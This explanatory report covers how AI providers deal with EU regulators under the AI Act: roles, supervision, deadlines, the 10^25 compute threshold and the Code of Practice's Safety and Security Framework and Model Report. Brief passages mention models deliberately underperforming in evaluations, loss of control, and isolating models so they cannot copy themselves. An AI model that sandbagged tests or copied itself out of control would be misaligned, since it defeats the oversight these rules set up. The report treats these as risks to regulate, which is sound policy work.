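# How AI providers deal with EU regulators before and after launch under the AI Act: systemic-risk reporting, conformity assessment and market surveillance

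## The two sets of rules, the regulators and the dates

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. Two parts of it matter most to companies that develop AI. The first covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can perform many tasks and go into many products. The second covers AI systems, the finished products that people use, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants. The Parliament and the Council added the chapter on models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

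In both parts the duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or body that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A business that only uses a system in its work is a deployer and has fewer duties. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules and move some supervision from national to EU level.

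### A law modelled on product safety

The high-risk rules follow the pattern of EU product-safety law, which covers toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer checks that its product meets the legal requirements, draws up documents to prove it, and puts the product on sale. National inspectors check goods already on the market and can order dangerous ones off the shelves. Lawyers call these later checks "market surveillance". Under Article 74, as it stands in the European Commission's *Article 74*, the EU's general regulation on market surveillance applies to AI systems, and any reference in it to a "product" includes them.

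Most duties are tied to the placing on the market, which is when a provider first makes a model or system available in the EU. Most products don't need a regulator's licence for this step. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider can usually do this itself, but some systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring, only biometric systems can need an outside assessment. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the relevant product law determines whether an outside assessment is needed.

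Providers do not need a licence to release a general-purpose model either. They must document the model and, if its training compute exceeds a threshold, notify the Commission. Their contact with regulators before launch is therefore mostly filings and voluntary exchanges.

### Models and systems

Suppose company A trains a large language model and sells access to it through an interface that other firms' software can call. Company B adds a screen for recruiters, a connection to a database of applications and instructions for ranking CVs, and sells the result to employers. A is the provider of a model and B is the provider of a system. *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that models are essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems themselves. B's tool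 is also high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of this category.

A and B have different duties. A must keep technical documentation on its model, give certain information to authorities and to firms like B, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. If A's model is among the most advanced, it counts as a model with systemic risk under the Act, and A must also assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, for instance from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. B's duties concern the recruitment tool and its effects on applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, B will have to manage the tool's risks, keep records, provide for human oversight, complete the conformity assessment and monitor the tool after sale.

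A is not responsible for B's tool merely because the tool contains A's model. But B can hardly prove that the tool is accurate or robust without knowing something about the model. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the supplier (A) and the system's provider (B), specifying the information, technical access and other help that B needs to comply. The AI Omnibus added AI models by name to the list of supplies that need such an agreement, and made breaches punishable by fines. The exemption for components under a free and open-source licence does not cover general-purpose models. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank paper, describes real supply chains as often far more complex and changeable than the roles that the Act defines in advance.

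The provider of a system can also change after sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns another system to a high-risk purpose. An employer that buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank candidates could therefore become a provider. The original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, in which case the employer would have a provider's duties but no right to the supplier's help.

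Many of the largest companies provide both models and systems. If A offers its own chatbot, for example, both sets of rules apply to it. A company also cannot avoid the model rules by keeping its model inside its own product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that building a model into one's own system, and then offering that system or putting it into service, normally counts as placing the model on the market. The exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it never applies to a model with systemic risk. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, have no separate category, and the European Commission treats a typical agent as a general-purpose model with an interface, and therefore as a system.

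### Who supervises what

*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, while national authorities supervise the rest.

| What the provider offers | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose AI model | AI Office |
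| A system built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group | AI Office, with exceptions |
| A system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Usually the national authority already responsible for that product |
| A high-risk system that a bank or insurer provides or uses for its financial services | Usually the national financial supervisor |
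| A high-risk system for policing, border control, justice or elections | The national data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions |
| A system for an EU institution's own use | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Most other systems | National market surveillance authority |

Article 75, which the AI Omnibus rewrote, gives the AI Office its share of supervision. The Commission's proposal, as circulated by the Council of the European Union, aimed to centralise oversight of "a large number of AI systems" in the Office. Under the final text, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office alone supervises a system if the same provider, or two developers within one undertaking, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. Putting models and products into separate subsidiaries therefore doesn't change who supervises the system.

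For example, if B builds the recruitment tool on A's model, B answers to a national authority. If A or a subsidiary of A sells a similar tool, the AI Office supervises it. The AI Office also supervises the tool, whoever made the model, if it is part of a social network that the Commission has designated as "very large" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In that case, the supervisors start from the platform's own risk assessments and audits under that Act.

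National authorities still supervise four kinds of system even if one company makes both the model and the system. These are systems related to products in Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure, certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide, and systems for the administration of justice. The AI Office's competence also covers only providers. An employer that buys A's recruitment tool is a deployer and remains under national supervision, even if the AI Office supervises A.

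Article 75 also sets out how the two levels deal with each other:

- A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it. The Office must reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why it will not.
- A national authority may be unable to finish an investigation of B's tool because it cannot get information about A's model. It can then turn to the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.
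- If a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside conformity assessment, the Office is responsible for that assessment and notified bodies carry it out on the Commission's behalf.

The AI Office may not have enough staff for all this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people at the end of July 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Omnibus added a clause promising the Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the annual budget.

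Member states have been slow to appoint their national authorities under the Act. Each must appoint at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. The notifying authority designates the notified bodies and checks that they remain competent, but does not examine AI itself. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for these appointments, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 states. For three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain), the designation still awaited final adoption, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. By mid-June, a tracker on artificialintelligenceact.eu rated the situation as clear in nine states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Austria, for example, had a service desk to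 answer questions about the Act but had not yet appointed the authorities.

The European AI Board and the Scientific Panel advise the regulators but cannot give orders to providers. The Board brings together the member states and helps national authorities coordinate their work. Its meeting on 17 September 2026 covered enforcement priorities, recent AI incidents and conformity assessment before launch (Brinsa, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, 2026). The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts who support the AI Office and the national authorities. It first met shortly before enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

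### The dates

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* attributes this extension to their need for time to adapt. The Commission could not enforce these duties or fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026, a year after they first applied.

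Enforcement of the Act's prohibitions also began on 2 August 2026. Transparency rules took effect the same day, including a requirement that chatbots tell users they are dealing with AI. Generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The original dates were sixteen and twelve months earlier, respectively.

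The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which define high-risk systems and set out the requirements and duties, according to the amended wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The provisions on market surveillance have formally applied since August 2026, but they have little effect on high-risk systems yet because the definition of those systems does not yet apply.

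Article 111(2) also exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date from the high-risk rules, unless their design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date extends the exemption to all later units of the same type and model. B could therefore launch its recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without a conformity assessment, as long as the design did not change significantly. It is uncertain how often a regularly updated AI product can meet that condition.

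Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The date appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market, so it is better read as the end of their exemption. On that reading, a recruitment tool first sold to a ministry in 2028 has to comply from the start. The law firm Cooley instead presents 2030 as a new deadline for all systems intended for public authorities.

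### Why the legislators postponed the high-risk rules

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply to Annex III systems.

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council give two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards on how to meet the requirements were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. They argue that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs without justification. According to Cooley, companies would have had to demonstrate conformity without finished benchmarks. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that industry, including banks, was relieved.

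The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, whom the legislators consulted, voiced concern in January 2026 about postponing the core high-risk rules and asked for the delay to be as short as possible. The second reason for the delay is also awkward, because the governments that voted for more time in the Council had themselves been late in appointing their authorities. For people whom these systems assess, such as job applicants, the effect goes beyond the sixteen-month wait, because every system launched in the meantime can benefit from the exemption for existing products.

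The case for the delay depends on what happens before December 2027. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again, and only one standard had appeared by October 2026. Under the preamble, the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time", with no consequence if it fails. A provider that waits for the full set of standards before starting work is taking a risk.

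Besides postponing dates, the AI Omnibus banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. It moved machinery to the part of Annex I where sectoral law governs and most of the Act does not apply directly. It also narrowed the term "safety component", so that a function which only assists users or improves performance does not make a system high-risk unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Parliament and the Council kept, in simplified form, the public registration of systems that fall in a high-risk area but that their providers judge to be harmless. The Commission had wanted to drop this requirement.

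## When a provider must notify the Commission of a model

Company A has to assess and reduce large-scale risks only if its language model counts as a model with systemic risk. Articles 51 and 52 of the Act set out how a model gets that status. The provider estimates how much computation the training takes and notifies the Commission if the figure is high enough. The Commission rules on any objections and can give a model the status on its own initiative.

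### The capability test and the compute presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says it expects the bar to rise as models improve.

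The Act leaves the Commission to add benchmarks for this test through later legislation. Until then, providers rely mainly on the presumption in Article 51(2) that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

The model must also be general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the higher threshold, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 operations.

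The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The 2025 text still seems to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates the guidelines to April and July 2026, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, another firm's guide, lists them under 18 July 2025.

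### Which computation counts

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The European Commission reads this as everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples that the provider throws away | Yes |
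| Training other models whose parameters go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a "parent" model from which this one learns (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

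A provider can estimate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. It can also work from the model's design. For large language models in which every parameter is active all the time, the Commission gives this approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token, about two to process the text and then four to adjust the model. If A's model has 200 billion parameters (2 × 10^11) and A trains it on 10 trillion tokens (10^13), training takes about 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This is 20% over the threshold, so A must notify the Commission.

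The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement, so the true figure for A's model could be anywhere between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.56 × 10^25. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith could actually be above the threshold, but the Commission does not ask it to add the margin to its estimate. Close to the threshold, the choice of estimation method can therefore determine whether a provider has to notify.

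### Why the notice can fall due before training ends

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when its model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger usually applies earlier. Developers have to plan large training runs and reserve computing capacity in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the relevant part of the Act's preamble, gives this reason for the early trigger.

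The guidelines also tell providers to make their estimate before the main pre-training run starts. Suppose A trains its model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission uses in one of its examples. The run takes about 28 days and passes 10^25 operations on day 24. A knew the size of the run when it reserved the chips. Even if it completed its estimate on the first day of training, the notice is due by about the halfway point. If the two weeks started only when the run passed 10^25 operations, A could send its notice more than a week after training had finished.

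In the notice, the European Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Providers give information about the model's risks and safeguards separately. According to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers notify by contacting the AI Office, which has practical guidance for them.

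A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the model's compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as work on the same model. If a provider launches a model at 9 × 10^24 operations and later adds 2 × 10^24 through more training, the model exceeds the threshold and the provider must notify the Commission, even though the model is already on sale.

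This broad concept of a model also matters for models launched before August 2025, which have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies that extension to a model's whole lifecycle, so an update released in 2026 may also qualify if the provider built it on the same pre-training run. Providers that were training or planning a model on 2 August 2025 for later release had two weeks from that date to notify the Commission.

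It is less clear how certain a provider must be that its model will meet the threshold. Article 52 uses the word "known", while the guidelines say that a notification may be necessary once the provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes the point at which the developer commits resources to pre-training, but calls for more clarity on what counts as reasonable certainty. The Act's exemption for research and development before release adds to the doubt, because a model still in training has not reached the market.

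### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A provider can submit arguments with its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

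The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A, whose model is at 1.2 × 10^25, has a better case than a provider whose model is at ten times that figure. A's case also gets stronger as other companies' models improve, because the Commission compares A's model with the most advanced models at the time of notification.

If a provider argues that its model is harmless because filters block dangerous requests, the Commission will reject the argument, since a model that needs such safeguards still poses the risk. The provider can rely on the filters later, when it has to show how it reduces the risk.

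Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its views and give it access to the file. The Commission must also give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to reply, and submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. The provider must therefore meet the obligations for models with systemic risk until the Commission agrees that its model is not one. Developers replace their models often, so an acceptance that takes many months may be of little use.

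After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that the decision relied on seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

### Designation by the Commission

Since 2 August 2025, the Commission has been able to act without a notice from the provider. For example, if a provider fails to give a required notice, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The provider's duties date back to when the model first had high-impact capabilities.

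The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold is equivalent to the most advanced ones. It must assess the model against the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include size, capabilities and number of users. In that case, the provider's duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision.

The Commission can begin this second procedure itself or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. An alert under Article 90(1)(a) is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, but it does not oblige the Commission to designate the model. Because the panel did not meet until shortly before enforcement began, this route was unavailable in practice for most of the first year.

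A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation based on Annex XIII once six months have passed since the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a provider that notified its model as required and failed to rebut the presumption, even if newer models soon far surpass that model.

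### Companies that modify another company's model

The Act does not specify when a business that further trains an existing model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission considers that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is further training that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

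Suppose company C trains A's model further on legal texts, using 3 × 10^24 operations. This is below the threshold of 4 × 10^24, one third of the 1.2 × 10^25 operations used to train A's model, so C does not become the provider of a model. C may still be the provider of the system it builds with the model.

If C does not know how much compute A used and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. C is still below that. The two versions of the rule can give different results, however. A company that used 3.5 × 10^24 operations would exceed this threshold even though it would be below the one based on A's actual compute.

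A company above the threshold takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. It must notify the Commission and assess the risks of the modified model. Its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. In 2025 it expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold. But computation is a poor guide to changes in risk, since a small amount of further training can weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a company that did such training as a provider, though the company would have little warning. One of six external studies that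 the European Commission (2025) released through its Joint Research Centre proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour instead.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an interface and never controls its parameters, the original provider may count as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case.

### What a compute count misses

Erben and colleagues point out that compute is a practical test because it has tracked capability fairly well, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it directs regulation at the companies with the most resources. In 2024 the European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, so most small developers would not come near the threshold.

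Checking the figures is harder because the Commission starts from the provider's own estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two estimation methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. The AI Office has since opened a reporting tool for people who work with providers.

A greater difficulty is that compute has become a weaker sign of what a model can do, partly because of distillation. Suppose A publishes its model, and another company uses it to write 10 trillion tokens of private training text for a model with 20 billion parameters. Writing the text takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, and training the smaller model takes 1.2 × 10^24. The total of 5.2 × 10^24 is about half the threshold, because the 1.2 × 10^25 that went into A's model does not count. If the company generated three times as much text and kept only the best third, its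 total would rise to 1.3 × 10^25 and it would have to notify. The filtering might make the smaller model somewhat better, but hardly enough to explain the difference in legal treatment.

The threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. This is a gap because models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before they answer, and they do better with more computation. The training that teaches them to do this does count towards the threshold. The count also does not reflect tools such as web search or the ability to run code. The Commission considers tools only if a provider contests its model's status, or if it decides to examine the model itself.

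The threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Each provider would have to notify the Commission and either accept the extra duties or contest them, and the AI Office would have to handle every case.

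### Plans to change the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to relieve their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio support a revision.

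The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on an MLex report about an internal note. As of April, the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, and the AI Omnibus left it at 10^25.

A higher threshold would free the less advanced models from the extra duties, but it would do nothing about small models that are more capable than their compute suggests. For those, the Commission needs a test of capability. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another of the external studies, outline one in three steps:

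1. Run the model on a set of existing benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming.
2. Combine the results into one score. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few underlying factors behind many related results.
3. Compare the score with that of a reference model chosen by the regulator. Models at or above that level have high-impact capabilities.

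To save effort, testers would not have to run the remaining benchmarks on a model that does badly on individual ones. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it would now set the threshold well below the most advanced models. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months, and propose measures against companies that deliberately make their models underperform.

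A benchmark test would fit the Act's wording better than a compute threshold, since the legal definition is about capabilities. But benchmarks can't be run before a model exists, and forecasts of the results are less reliable than a training compute budget. The Commission would probably still need a compute threshold to get early notice, and could then use benchmarks to decide which of the notified models keep their systemic-risk status.

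Another study in the collection, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, as a possible criterion besides capability, because some problems, such as bias, become systemic only through wide use. These proposals all come from outside experts, and the Commission has not adopted any of them as its position.

### How many models providers have notified

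The number of notified models is not public. The European Commission confirms in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its help site, that the AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025, but gives no count. The only public indications of scale are the Commission's 2024 description of the field as "a handful of companies" and the more recent forecast of tens of models.

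Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. No official list appears to be public as of early December 2026. A model in training may have good reason to be left off, since an entry would reveal the company's plans to competitors, but that reason is much weaker once the model is on sale. Without the list, a business such as B cannot look up whether the model it builds on is classified as having systemic risk, and researchers cannot tell whether a provider has failed to notify.

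## What the AI Office receives about a model before release

After a provider notifies the Commission, the AI Office knows that a large model is coming and roughly how much compute its training takes. It learns about the model's dangers and safeguards mainly from two later documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the provider manages systemic risk across all its models, and the Model Report covers one model.

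The underlying duties are in Article 55(1) of the Act, which the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarizes as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and securing the model against digital and physical intrusion. But Article 55 sets no date by which A must show its risk assessment to the AI Office, and it mentions neither document. Both documents come from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that most of the relevant providers have signed. The rest of this section assumes that A has signed it, except where it discusses companies that haven't.

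Following the Code does not guarantee that A complies with the Act. The chapter's stated objectives caution that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, describes adherence to the Code as giving this presumption, but the first reading fits the Code's caveat better. Signing does have practical benefits, since the Commission promised signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other providers, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

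### The Safety and Security Framework

Under the Code, A's Framework must contain:

- the points in a model's development at which A will run quick extra tests, for example after a certain amount of training, and the reasons for choosing them;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards A would need as its models become more capable;
- a forecast of when A expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its models so far;
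- an account of whether and how governments and other outsiders influence A's decisions to release models;
- the division of responsibility for systemic risk within the company;
- the procedure for updating the Framework.

The forecast gives the AI Office some warning of models that do not exist yet. A provider can express it as a range of dates or as probabilities, but must explain its assumptions.

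The provider has to confirm the Framework, meaning that it obtains the necessary internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission or at least two weeks before launch, whichever is earlier. It must then give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirmation, so the Office should have the Framework at least a week before launch.

A must review the Framework within 12 months of launching a model, and every 12 months after that. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the Framework has become inadequate or its staff are not following it. For example, an incident with a similar model might show that A's safeguards are weaker than it assumed. In the review, A looks ahead over the next 12 months and records any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them.

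When A updates the Framework, it sends the AI Office the new version with a log of the changes. But the filing rule does not mention the review itself, so the Office may have to ask for the record of departures.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document could look like for a hypothetical developer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based it mainly on the Code.

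### Identifying and testing the risks

Before launch, A must carry out a full risk assessment of the model and put the results in the Model Report. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then considers which of them are systemic, taking into account whether they arise from the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale.

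Four risks are on every signatory's list, whatever the result of that exercise. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines them in detail:

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier or more harmful, for example by helping a novice to produce a weapon |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
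| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

For each risk on its list, A develops scenarios of how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. The estimates may be numbers or ratings such as "moderate".

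Much of the evidence comes from model evaluations. These have to bring out everything the model can do, because a model that refuses a dangerous task, or deliberately does it badly, can seem less capable than it is. The provider's testers must have skills and tools that match those of the people likely to misuse the model. They also need access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations.

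A must also have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or A cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, A must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The evaluators must have relevant expertise and adequate information security, and must be independent of A in their finances, operations and management. In the Model Report, A explains why it chose them and includes any reports they have written, as far as confidentiality agreements permit.

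The Code doesn't require A to use a government institute. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British government's testing body would not get access to new models from the two companies. Withholding access would not by itself breach the Code if other qualified evaluators tested the models.

### Deciding whether the model is safe enough

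A compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its Framework. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, A can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

For cyber offence, A might place a model in tier 1 if it can find known flaws in ordinary software, and in tier 2 if it can break into a well-defended company network by itself. Suppose A sets the threshold for tier 2 at two out of ten such networks, and the model breaks into one in A's tests. The model is formally in tier 1, but A must apply a safety margin because the tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and later improvements may add to them. A could therefore use the tier 2 safeguards already.

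The Code permits A to proceed only if A determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, A must add safeguards, restrict or postpone the release as necessary, and assess the risks again. A might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, or give access only to vetted users at first. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them, and A must test whether they do.

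Such safeguards are of little use if someone steals the model and removes them, so A must define which attackers it will protect the model against. These must include insiders and non-state groups. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. A foreign intelligence service could do much more, but A has to plan for one only if it expects such services to attack.

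The security measures in the Code include encrypting the model's parameters, keeping a register of every device that stores them, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and isolating the model so that it cannot copy itself elsewhere. A provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. These security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download.

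### The Model Report

The central part of the Model Report is A's detailed justification for why the remaining risks are acceptable. A must state its safety margins, explain how it decided to release the model, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The report also has to contain:

- a description of the model's design, training, expected uses and intended behaviour, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user writes anything);
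- the results of the risk assessment and of all relevant evaluations, with an explanation of how A ran and scored them;
- a comparison of the risks with and without the safeguards;
- the safeguards, their limitations and the security measures;
- A's plans for developing the model over the next six months;
- any developments that change the wider risk landscape, for example if the model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

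A must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs with the results of each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can check A's interpretation. For example, if A reports a low score on a hacking test, the samples might show that the model refused to try or that the test software crashed. Five samples would often be too few to reveal such a problem, but the Office can ask for more.

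A must give the AI Office access to the report by the time A places the model on the market. A can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers that A is acting in good faith and A submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for release and the changes to the risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed test results and the description of the safeguards. The Office may therefore have to wait three weeks after launch for the evidence behind the justification.

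The Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws require them, and must protect confidential information. A provider has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive details. Small and medium-sized companies can put less detail in the Model Report.

### A timeline for A's model

Suppose A has no Framework yet, starts training its model on 1 February 2027 and launches it on 1 June. If A notifies the Commission on the last permitted day, the dates are as follows, leaving aside public holidays:

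| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | A completes its compute estimate and starts pre-training |
| 15 February | A notifies the Commission |
| 1 March | Pre-training ends |
| 15 March | Last day for A to confirm its Framework |
| 22 March | Last day for A to give the AI Office the unredacted Framework |
| 12 April to 7 May | External evaluators test the model for 20 business days |
| 1 June | A launches the model, and the Model Report is due |
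| 22 June | Last day for the full report if A qualifies for a delay |
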